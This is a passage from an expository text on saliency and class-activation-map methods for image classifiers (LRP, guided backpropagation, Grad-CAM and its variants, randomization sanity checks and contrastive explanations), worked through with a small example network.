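Here xᵢ is the activation of the lower unit i, wᵢⱼ⁺ is its weight to the upper unit j if that weight is positive and zero otherwise, and Rⱼ is the relevance of j. Each lower unit receives a share of Rⱼ in proportion to its positive contribution to j. The first layer needs a different rule, the zᵝ-rule, which accounts for the range of possible pixel values.

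For "spoonbill", the z⁺-rule divides the logit of 4 into 2 for the body, 1 for the beak and 1 for the water, as before. For "flamingo", the beak's weight is negative, so the rule gives the beak nothing and divides the logit of 2 into 1.33 for the body and 0.67 for the water. A simpler rule that keeps negative weights gives 2 for the body, −1 for the beak and 1 for the water, which shows that the beak counts against "flamingo". But in a ReLU network without biases, that rule adds nothing new because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

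Gu and colleagues tested whether LRP's maps depend on the class. They ran AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on ImageNet photographs and drew maps for the three most probable classes and ten others chosen at random. For each photograph, the maps were almost identical across classes. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers. Relevance can flow only through units that were active or held a maximum in the forward pass, whichever class it starts from, and these units determine most of the pattern. They judged the similarity by looking at examples, but the cause they describe applies to any photograph. To make the maps depend more on the class, they propose a contrastive version of LRP, which subtracts a second map representing the other classes.

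### How guided backpropagation reconstructs the image

Guided backpropagation has a similar weakness. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the method approximately returns the input image, whichever class is chosen. Such a network has learned nothing, so the map has no decision process to explain.

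The reason is easiest to see for a single patch. A filter is active only if it resembles the patch at least slightly, so every active filter has a component in the patch's direction. Its other components are random. When guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with only positive weights, the random components largely cancel out and the patch remains. The plain gradient uses both positive and negative weights, so the shared component cancels out too and only noise is left.

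This works well in convolutional networks because their filters are small. For filters of 3×3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an accurate reconstruction. In a fully connected network, where each unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 filters in a convolutional one. Deconvolution produced only noise in the small random network until Nie and colleagues added max pooling, after which it also reconstructed the image.

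The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so they also experimented with a trained VGG-16. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed.

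Training somewhat affects guided backpropagation, because trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the map reconstructs only part of the image. But when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the later, fully connected ones, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. The map therefore shows which parts of the image get through the convolutional layers, but very little about how the network uses them to choose a class. Prabhushankar and AlRegib, who teach guided backpropagation as a direct method, include this criticism in their course and show nearly identical maps for "airliner" and "bus".

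Gu and colleagues say that plain gradients can't discriminate between classes. This seems to contradict Nie and colleagues' measurements, but the two papers use different criteria. A map is class-sensitive if it changes with the class. Noisy gradients change a lot, but the map for "cat" doesn't necessarily mark the cat, nor the map for "dog" the dog.

### Randomizing the parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned a similar idea into a general test. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned parameters with random ones. They compared the maps before and after in two ways:

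- **Cascading randomization** starts at the output and randomizes one layer or block after another, until nothing learned is left. Inception v3 took 17 stages.
- **Independent randomization** changes one layer and leaves the others trained.

In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. A map that explains the relationship between images and labels should differ between this network and a normal one.

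Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. On the network trained with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. A viewer could still see the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels' values, also stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues used absolute values. When they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

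This can happen in the small network if randomization reverses the signs of the three spoonbill weights. The contributions then become −2, −1, −0.5 and −0.5. A map of absolute values would look the same as before, while the signs in a signed map would flip. Multiplying by the input makes such similarities likely, because the input doesn't change. On handwritten digits, for example, the black background has a value of zero, so it gets zero attribution whatever the parameters are.

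Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some of these heat maps. They use a single convolutional layer to show why. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding units are active. In an evenly coloured area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at edges. Viewers who expect to see the object's outline may mistake the edges for an explanation.

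### Criticism of the randomization test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test confuses the effect of the model with that of the task. If a photograph shows a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object because there is nothing else to mark. The paper defines new tasks to separate the two effects. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), these tasks combine several objects or parts of objects in one image, so that the relevant features have a known position. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

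This weakens the claim that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the parameters at all. It doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, who had already found that the trained convolutional layers affect which patches appear. A map can depend on those layers and still be nearly the same for every class.

The order of randomization matters too. Starting from the output leaves the early layers trained, so their feature maps stay the same. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of a VGG-16, and the maps of its own LRP variant hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. That could be a fault of the method, or the maps may have correctly shown the large part of the network's learning that was still in place. The paper acknowledges the known shortcomings of randomizing from the top and uses the test only as a complement to others. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review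 of evaluation methods, lists versions that randomize all layers at once, work upwards from the input, or average the results over noisy copies of the image to make them more stable.

The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized all the parameters of a vision transformer for medical images and compared the model's built-in heat maps before and after. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but the most important tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what one would expect by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is almost always high for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (4, 5, 5, 4) and (5, 4, 4, 5) rank the four positions in opposite order but have a cosine similarity of 0.98. RISE's maps also had a cosine similarity near 1, which isn't surprising,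 since every RISE score includes the average over all masks.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still follows the original top-down procedure, and it also found that the maps were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. There is no agreed threshold for "similar". Passing is also a weak result, since a program that drew random dots would always pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and still lists guided backpropagation and deconvolution as failing the parameter test.

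Nie and colleagues changed the class directly and found that the maps from those two methods stayed nearly the same, so the case against using them to explain a choice between classes doesn't depend on the randomization test. The warning against judging heat maps by eye also stands, and the later work extends it to judging them by a single number. Someone who runs the test today should randomize the whole network as well as its last layers, and compare the ranking and the top pixels, with and without signs. Drawing the map for a second class takes little extra work. If the maps for "spoonbill" and "flamingo" look the same, neither can explain why the network scored one class higher than the other, even if both maps change a lot when the parameters change.

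## Class activation maps: asking about one class at a time

The gradient methods in the previous section trace a class score back to the pixels. Class activation mapping, or CAM, stops at the last feature maps and computes how much each position in them contributed to one class's logit. At this depth, a channel may respond to a beak or a body. Zhou and colleagues introduced CAM for networks that, like the small network, end in global average pooling and a single linear layer.

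### Splitting a logit by position

Such a network averages each feature map and then adds up the averages, using the class's weights. The order of these two steps doesn't matter, so the logit of class c can be written in two ways:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)].

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), wₖ is that channel's weight for the class, and Z is the number of cells in a map. The expression in square brackets is the CAM. It has one value for each position, and the mean of these values is the logit.

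In the small network, the spoonbill weights for body, beak and water are 2, 2 and 1. The top-left cell of the CAM is therefore 2 × 4 = 8, the top-right cell is 2 × 2 = 4, and each water cell is 1 × 2 = 2. The other classes have different weights for the same feature maps:

| Class | CAM | Mean (the logit) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill | [8, 4; 2, 2] | 4 |
| Flamingo | [8, −4; 2, 2] | 2 |
| Fox | [−4, 0; −2, −2] | −2 |

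Both birds' maps mark the water, so a viewer can see that the network relies on it.

Zhou and colleagues produce a heat map by enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph. In one example, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marks the round upper part and the map for "palace" marks the flat lower part.

When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt networks to suit CAM, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points in most cases. The drop was largest for AlexNet, whose error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%. When they used max pooling instead of average pooling before the last layer, the network classified about equally well, but its maps located objects less accurately. They believe average pooling encourages a network to find every part of an object, whereas with max pooling it only needs to find the most distinctive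 part.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the architectural requirement by taking the channel weights from gradients. The method has four steps:

1. Backpropagate from the logit y of the chosen class to the feature maps of a convolutional layer.
2. Average the gradients within each channel to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j)).
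4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation.

The output y can be a class score or any other output that has a gradient, such as the answer to a question about a picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network for the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap, the map for the answer "red" marked the lower part and the map for "yellow" marked the cap.

On the small network, Grad-CAM and CAM agree up to scale. Each cell counts for a quarter of its channel's average, so the gradient is wₖ/4 in every cell, and so is the average αₖ. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM divided by 4:

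- Spoonbill: [2, 1; 0.5, 0.5]
- Flamingo: [2, −1; 0.5, 0.5]

Gradient times activation gives the same values, which add up to the logit. The same derivation works for any network with this ending, with Z in place of 4. The main text of the Grad-CAM paper gives αₖ as equal to wₖ, but its appendix includes the factor 1/Z, which disappears when the map is scaled for display. AlRegib and Prabhushankar class CAM as a direct method and Grad-CAM as a targeted one, although here the displayed maps differ only by the ReLU.

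The ReLU changes the flamingo's −1 to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by saying that negative positions probably belong to other classes. The ReLU also helps to locate objects. Without it, the localization error on ImageNet rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. But the map then makes the beak look as if it had no effect, when it counts against "flamingo".

The map also depends on which output is used. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, point out that some implementations start from the probability after softmax instead of the logit. On the small network, using the probability moves the peak of the spoonbill map from the body to the beak, as it did with occlusion. Two programs described as Grad-CAM can therefore highlight different parts of the bird.

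### Choosing a layer

Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last convolutional layer, which is still the standard advice in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The features there are the most closely related to the classes, and the maps still have a spatial layout, though a coarse one. On a 224×224 image, each cell covers 16×16 pixels in a 14×14 map and 32×32 in a 7×7 map.

Enlarging the map makes it smoother without adding any information. The spoonbill's body has a value of 8 and its beak 4, so linear interpolation gives 6 halfway between them. The heat map is then brighter in the gap than on the beak, although the network computed no value for the gap. Thin objects can disappear. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a segmentation network on Grad-CAM maps, and it missed the bicycles in one picture. They suggest the low resolution was the cause.

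Zhou and colleagues obtained finer maps by removing some of the later layers. This increased the resolution of GoogLeNet's maps from 7×7 to 14×14 and reduced the localization error from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the shortened network classified objects less accurately. Guided Grad-CAM also gives finer maps, but the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, and only the coarse Grad-CAM part distinguishes between classes.

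Earlier layers give finer maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located the object less and less well at shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed most where the network shrinks its feature maps. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to the averaging of gradients. Suppose an early channel detects edges, and a photograph shows a cat and a dog. Stronger edges on the cat might raise the "cat" logit, with a gradient of 0.3, while stronger edges on the dog lower it, with a gradient of −0.3. The gradients distinguish the two animals, but their average is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the map.

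Averaging the gradient loses nothing in the last layer of the small network, because the gradient is the same in every cell. It can lose information in a network like VGG-16, whose fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. For example, if the only feature map is [1, 0; 0, 2] and a class has a weight of 4 for the top-left cell and 0 for the others, the logit of 4 comes entirely from the top left. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM returns [1, 0; 0, 2], which peaks at the bottom right, where the class's weight is 0.

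*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead. In this example, that gives the correct map, [4, 0; 0, 0]. The paper proves that if a network ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM marks the locations the network used, and that Grad-CAM does not guarantee this. In one of the paper's examples, Grad-CAM makes it look as if a network recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM shows that other parts of the image contributed.

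A coarse map can still be useful when the evidence is in a clearly separate part of the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on pictures from an image search to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM marked people's faces and hair. They then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, and the maps marked objects such as white coats and stethoscopes.

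### What Grad-CAM++ changes

Grad-CAM may give too little weight to small objects. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each. Suppose an image contains three objects of the same class, and one activates 15 cells of the first map, another activates 4 cells of the second, and the last activates 2 cells of the third. If the gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest object appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest.

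Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aₖ(i, j) · ReLU(gₖ(i, j)), with aₖ(i, j) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(i, j) · ΣAₖ).

Here gₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the logit at that cell and ΣAₖ is the sum of the channel's activations. This formula simplifies the published one, and the coefficient is zero where the gradient is zero. A channel with a large total activation gets smaller coefficients, which partly compensates for the size of the object.

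For "spoonbill" on the small network, the coefficients are 1/4 for the body and 1/3 each for the beak and the water. The channel weights are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.33, and the map is [2, 1.33; 0.67, 0.67]. The beak is now two thirds as bright as the body instead of half, but the body is still the brightest.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ by showing VGG-16 only the highlighted parts of ImageNet photographs. The network's confidence fell by 36.8% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.6% with Grad-CAM. But a map that marks a larger area leaves more of the photograph visible, which may account for some of the difference. On another dataset, PASCAL VOC, confidence again fell less with Grad-CAM++, but it rose more often with Grad-CAM (in 21.4% of images, compared with 19.0%).

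Lerma and Lucas doubt that the coefficients matter. They object that the derivation has only one equation per class, which can't determine a separate coefficient for every cell, and that it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. In one VGG-16 example, nearly all the coefficients were between 0.48 and 0.53. The pattern was similar across 10,000 images, apart from a few extreme values, such as −1,398,101, which occur when the denominator is close to zero. If every coefficient is about ½, Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. Lerma and Lucas report that Grad-CAM++ did no better than this simpler method in most cases.

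Removing negative gradients before the addition can give a different map from applying a ReLU after it. Suppose the spoonbill's body extends slightly into the top-right cell, with an activation of 1 there. For "flamingo", Grad-CAM adds 0.5 for the body and −1 for the beak, and the ReLU turns −0.5 into 0. Removing the negative gradients first drops the beak channel from the sum, so the cell gets 0.5 and the map marks the spoonbill's beak as evidence for "flamingo".

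### Two classes, one peak

The spoonbill and flamingo maps both peak on the body. After the ReLU, with each map scaled to a maximum of 1, they are [1, 0.5; 0.25, 0.25] and [1, 0; 0.25, 0.25]. Someone who looks only at the brightest area will see the same explanation for both classes, although the beak accounts for the whole difference between their logits.

Scaling also hides the class scores. The flamingo map looks as strong as the spoonbill map, even though the flamingo logit is half as large. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked them correctly, though the probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, had fallen to about 10⁻²⁰. They regard this as robustness, but it also means that a convincing map for a class is no evidence that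 the network predicted that class.

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how often different classes produce the same map. For each image, they drew a map for each of the two most probable classes, took the top 5% of pixels in each map, and calculated the share of these pixels that the two maps had in common. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%.

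They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those it classified correctly. Besides Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, they tested three related methods. Score-CAM, as Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, describes it, masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score to set that channel's weight. Ablation-CAM measures how much the score drops when a channel is removed, and LayerCAM weights each position separately by its gradient. The p-values for ImageNet were:

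| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

A value below 0.05 counts as a pass. Ten of the 20 combinations passed, five of them on DenseNet. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, while Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, passed on all four networks. CASE removes what a class shares with the classes the network confuses it with.

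The DenseNet results depend on the layer. When Williamson and colleagues switched from the last convolution to the normalization layer just before pooling, only Score-CAM of the five methods still passed. They attribute this to the last convolution's sparse, selective activations. A simpler explanation may be that this convolution contributes only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier in the standard DenseNet-201 design, so a map based on it leaves out most of the evidence for either class.

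The test has other limits:

- A p-value doesn't give the size of the overlap, which the paper shows only in histograms. A value near 1 does indicate that the overlap tended to be above 50%, but not that the maps were identical.
- The 50% threshold is a choice. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%.
- On a 7×7 map, 5% of the image is only about two and a half cells, so the test mainly compares the positions of the peaks. The small network would fail, although its two maps have opposite signs at the beak before the ReLU.
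- With 20 tests, a few low p-values can occur by chance. A standard correction would require p < 0.0025, and Grad-CAM++ on ConvNeXt would no longer pass.
- The second dataset, CIFAR-100, adds little. The reported results for it cover only DenseNet-201, retrained with five random seeds, and every method passed each time.

### How much overlap to expect

The second most probable class is often similar to the first, and a faithful map for it should then mark some of the same areas. The spoonbill's body contributes 2 to both birds' logits, so a map for "flamingo" that left out the body would be wrong. *Finer-CAM* (2025) compared the final-layer weights of different classes and found that many pairs are highly similar. Standard CAM methods show what raises a class's logit, including features that also raise the logits of similar classes.

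Williamson and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that the maps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than those for "terrier" and "poodle". But their test applies the same threshold to every pair, so a failure could mean that the method ignores the class or that the network uses the same evidence for both classes.

Comparing the predicted class with a very different one avoids some of this ambiguity. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) correlated the maps for the most and least probable classes. Guided backpropagation did worst, producing almost identical maps for "cat" and "bed", while perturbation methods produced negatively correlated maps. On the small network, the correlation is 0.58 between the CAMs for the two birds and −0.58 between those for "spoonbill" and "fox". CAM is therefore class-sensitive here, even though its maps for the two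 birds share a peak.

To single out the beak, the ornithologist would have to bring both birds' scores into the same calculation.

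## Explaining why one class was chosen rather than another

Most everyday why-questions resemble the ornithologist's. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. His first major finding is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why P happened instead of some Q, often without stating Q.

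Leaving Q unsaid can cause misunderstandings. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) takes the story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who used it to show that an answer depends on the alternatives the speaker has in mind.

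Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, turned this idea into a rule, the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we have to name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. In Miller's example, a classifier labels a picture "crow" and someone asks why it didn't choose "magpie". Mentioning the beak, feathers and feet doesn't help, because magpies have them too. A good answer mentions the white colouring that a magpie would have. This answer is shorter than a full explanation and addresses what the person doesn't understand.

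Temple argued that contrastive questions are not special, because "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that answering this would take full explanations of both P and not-Q, which is more than the asker wants. Heat maps have the same problem. A viewer could compare the map for "spoonbill" with the map for "flamingo", but in the running example both maps peak on the body.

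All the methods in this section compare two or more classes for one photograph. In Miller's scheme, asking why the network labeled one photograph "spoonbill" but another "flamingo" is a different type of question, because it compares two events that both happened.

### Subtracting one class's map from another's

The simplest contrastive heat map is the difference between two class activation maps:

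- Spoonbill minus flamingo: [8, 4; 2, 2] − [8, −4; 2, 2] = [0, 8; 0, 0]
- Spoonbill minus fox: [8, 4; 2, 2] − [−4, 0; −2, −2] = [12, 4; 4, 4]

The two maps have means of 2 and 6, the differences between the logits. The ornithologist's map marks only the beak, while the fox's map marks everything, including the water.

Subtraction also removes features that have no effect on the choice. Suppose the body weights of all three classes were higher by 1. Every logit would rise by 1 and the probabilities would stay the same, but the body's value in the spoonbill CAM would rise from 8 to 12. Neither difference map would change.

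A difference map, like any heat map made from activations, can only mark features that are present. Suppose the network had a fourth channel for S-shaped necks, with a weight of 2 for "flamingo" and 0 for "spoonbill". A spoonbill's neck wouldn't activate it, so the channel would add nothing to the map, although the missing S-shape would be a good reason not to choose "flamingo". If the map does mark the spoonbill's neck, some channel must be responding to the neck that is there.

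### Counterfactual-CAM

Counterfactual-CAM, which comes from the Grad-CAM paper, is meant to answer "What if not P?" It follows Grad-CAM's steps but reverses the sign of the gradients:

L = ReLU(−Σₖ αₖAₖ).

Counterfactual-CAM shows the evidence against a class, which Grad-CAM's ReLU discards. In the small network, the Grad-CAM map for "spoonbill" is [2, 1; 0.5, 0.5]. Reversing the signs makes every cell negative, so the ReLU sets them all to zero. Nothing in the photograph can count against "spoonbill", because its weights are all positive and activations are never negative. For "flamingo", Counterfactual-CAM gives [0, 1; 0, 0], which marks the beak.

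This is why the map marked the cat in the photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat. AlRegib and Prabhushankar take the map to show what the network would have used without the dog, but the method never runs the network on the photograph with the dog removed. If we cover the spoonbill's body, the small network still predicts "spoonbill" from the beak and the water, which the blank map doesn't show.

### Contrast-CAM

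*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon et al., 2020) brings the contrast class into the backward pass. The idea comes from training, where the gradient of the loss shows how to change a network so that it predicts the correct label. Contrast-CAM treats Q as if it were the correct label. For the ornithologist's question, it computes the loss J(P, Q) for the spoonbill photograph with the label "flamingo", then continues like Grad-CAM, using the gradient of this loss instead of the logit's gradient.

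The paper uses two losses: cross-entropy for classifiers and mean squared error for networks that output a number. With Q as the label, cross-entropy is

J = −log p(Q) = log(Σ exp y(c)) − y(Q),

where y(c) is the logit of class c, p(c) is its probability, and the sum runs over all classes. Its gradient with respect to the feature maps A is

∂J/∂A = Σ p(c) ∂y(c)/∂A − ∂y(Q)/∂A.

The first term is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. If the network is almost certain of P, this average is close to P's gradient, so the result approaches the gradient of y(P) − y(Q). Contrast-CAM then gives nearly the same map as subtracting one CAM from the other.

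For the contrast with "flamingo", the beak channel's weight is 0.879 × 2 + 0.119 × (−2) + 0.002 × 0 + 2 = 3.52. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 7.04, compared with 8 for plain subtraction. The body and water weights are only −0.007 and −0.004. Averaging over the four cells reduces the beak's value to 1.76, and the ReLU sets the other values to 0, so the map is [0, 1.76; 0, 0]. A positive value means the feature raises the loss and therefore counts against "flamingo".

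The formula in AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) takes the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, whereas the one in the slides by Prabhushankar and AlRegib takes it with respect to the layer's activations. The slides fit the original description better, because that description mentions one gradient map per channel.

### The role of P in the loss

The loss is written J(P, Q), but P enters the gradient only through its probability, along with every other class. This affects the explanation when the network is uncertain. For "Why spoonbill, rather than fox?", Contrast-CAM gives the beak 3.04 (before the division by 4) instead of 4, because the flamingo has a probability of 12% and the beak lowers the flamingo's score.

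Suppose a bias raised the flamingo's logit to 4 as well. Each bird would then have a probability of about 50%, so the beak's contributions to the two would cancel out and the beak would disappear from the answer. The map would explain why the network chose a bird rather than a fox. To compare exactly two classes, one can backpropagate from the difference between their logits, which also takes a single backward pass.

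Prabhushankar and colleagues also consider the case where P and Q are the same class. The loss is then the ordinary training loss for P, and they interpret the map as showing what keeps the network from being fully confident. In the photograph with the bullmastiff, the map marked the cat. On the small network, the map for "spoonbill" is [−0.03, −0.96; −0.01, −0.01]. All four values are negative, so a final ReLU leaves nothing to mark. The 2022 paper includes this ReLU, but the 2020 paper doesn't mention one. Without it, a program that stretches the values over the full colour range would paint the two water cells brightest because they are the least negative.

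### Dogs, faults and stop signs

Most contrasts are uninformative. Prabhushankar and colleagues drew all 999 contrastive maps for the bullmastiff photograph and found that most of them marked the dog's face. "Why bullmastiff, rather than golf ball?" and "Why bullmastiff, rather than minibus?" have the same answer as "Why bullmastiff?" The maps were more useful for similar classes. For example, the map for "Why convertible, rather than coupe?" marked the car's roof.

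In a geological example, AlRegib and Prabhushankar used a ResNet-18 that sorts underground images into four classes, including faults, salt domes and horizons. Grad-CAM marked such a broad area around a fault that a viewer could think it was marking a salt dome. The contrastive map for "Why fault, rather than salt dome?" followed the fault more closely, and Counterfactual-CAM marked the horizons.

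AlRegib and Prabhushankar point out that the three maps together cover the whole image, and they take this as visual support for their claim that the three kinds of question make up a complete explanation. But Grad-CAM and Counterfactual-CAM show the positive and negative parts of the same map, so together they mark every position where that map isn't zero, regardless of the image or how good the network is.

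The most surprising example comes from a network that recognizes 14 kinds of traffic sign. Given a no-right-turn sign and the contrast class "stop", Contrast-CAM marked the bottom left corner. A person would more likely mention that the word "STOP" is missing. AlRegib and Prabhushankar explain that the stop sign is the only one of the 14 with a straight edge at the bottom left, so the network can rule out "stop" by checking that corner. (They call the stop sign hexagonal, though it has eight sides, and once call the other sign "No-Left".) The course slides label this map "Not Human Interpretable".

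If the explanation is right, the map shows a shortcut that Grad-CAM didn't, and this shortcut could fail when something hides the corner of a stop sign. But the explanation is only a guess about why the network relies on that corner, and AlRegib and Prabhushankar don't report testing it. Someone could test it by drawing a straight edge onto the round sign and seeing whether the "stop" logit rises.

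### Contrasts between numbers

Contrast-CAM also works on networks that output a number. Prabhushankar and colleagues used a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1. It gave a compressed photograph of a lighthouse a score of 0.58, and Grad-CAM marked almost the whole picture. The contrastive map for "Why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" marked distortions in the lighthouse. The map for "Why 0.58, rather than 1?" also marked the cliff and parts of the sky.

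These differences need explaining. For a single score, the mean squared error is (P − Q)², and its gradient is 2(P − Q) times the gradient of P. Changing Q from 0.75 to 1 therefore multiplies every value by the same factor, about 2.5, which shouldn't change the pattern. But the network rates the picture in patches, and each patch may have its own score and therefore its own factor. The paper also displays the values without normalizing them, so a stronger signal can make more of the picture visible. Either could account for the extra regions, so we shouldn't assume that the network rules out 0.75 and 1 for different reasons.

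### Using contrasts to improve a classifier

Contrastive Reasoning feeds contrastive gradients to a second classifier, a small network that learns to recognize noisy images from these gradients and the features the original network uses. According to AlRegib and Prabhushankar, this improved robustness by 4% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with artificial damage such as noise. On Office, where the test images come from a different setting than the training images, accuracy rose by 5.2%.

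They present these gains as indirect support for contrastive explanations. The gains suggest that the gradients contain useful information about the class, but the second classifier was trained to extract that information, whereas a person looking at a heat map has had no such training. An accurate second classifier also doesn't prove that the heat maps are faithful to the first one. AlRegib and Prabhushankar acknowledged in 2022 that no measures had been designed specifically for contrastive or counterfactual explanations.

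### Contrastive relevance propagation

Because the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) hardly change with the class, Gu and colleagues developed a contrastive version, CLRP:

R(CLRP) = max(0, R − R(dual)).

R is the ordinary LRP map for the chosen class. R(dual) stands for the opposite concept, such as "not a zebra", and starts with the same total relevance as R. Gu and colleagues construct it in two ways. CLRP1 divides the relevance equally among all the other classes, while CLRP2 keeps the chosen class but reverses the signs of its weights in the last layer.

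Suppose "flamingo" were the only other class in the small network. The LRP values for "spoonbill" were 2 for the body, 1 for the beak and 1 for the water. Sending the same total of 4 through the flamingo's positive weights gives 2.67 for the body and 1.33 for the water. The differences are −0.67, 1 and −0.33, so only the beak, whose difference is positive, remains. Both maps add up to 4, so neither can dominate the subtraction. An earlier contrastive method had to normalize its maps before subtracting them. Gu and colleagues object that its result then depends heavily on the maximum, which may be a single noisy pixel.

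In photographs of a zebra and an elephant, LRP marked both animals whichever class it was explaining, whereas both versions of CLRP marked only the animal of that class. Gu and colleagues admit that maps for similar classes still look similar. For CLRP1, one likely reason is that each of the 999 other ImageNet classes gets only about 0.1% of the relevance, so the closest competing class barely affects the result.

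They also replaced a 9×9-pixel patch at each map's brightest point with average pixel values and measured how far the activation for the correct class dropped:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

CLRP did better than LRP on both networks, but only slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. Guided backpropagation did so even though it gives nearly the same map for every class, so a large drop doesn't show that a method can tell classes apart. The drop shows that the brightest point matters to the class being tested, but that point may matter just as much to competing classes.

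CLRP2 can also compare units inside the network. For a photograph that VGG-16 labelled "toyshop", LRP gave nearly identical maps for eight units in a fully connected layer, while CLRP2 showed that some responded to the toy lion and others to the gorilla or the panda. Covering the patch that CLRP2 picked out for a unit usually reduced that unit's activation most.

### Starting from the probability

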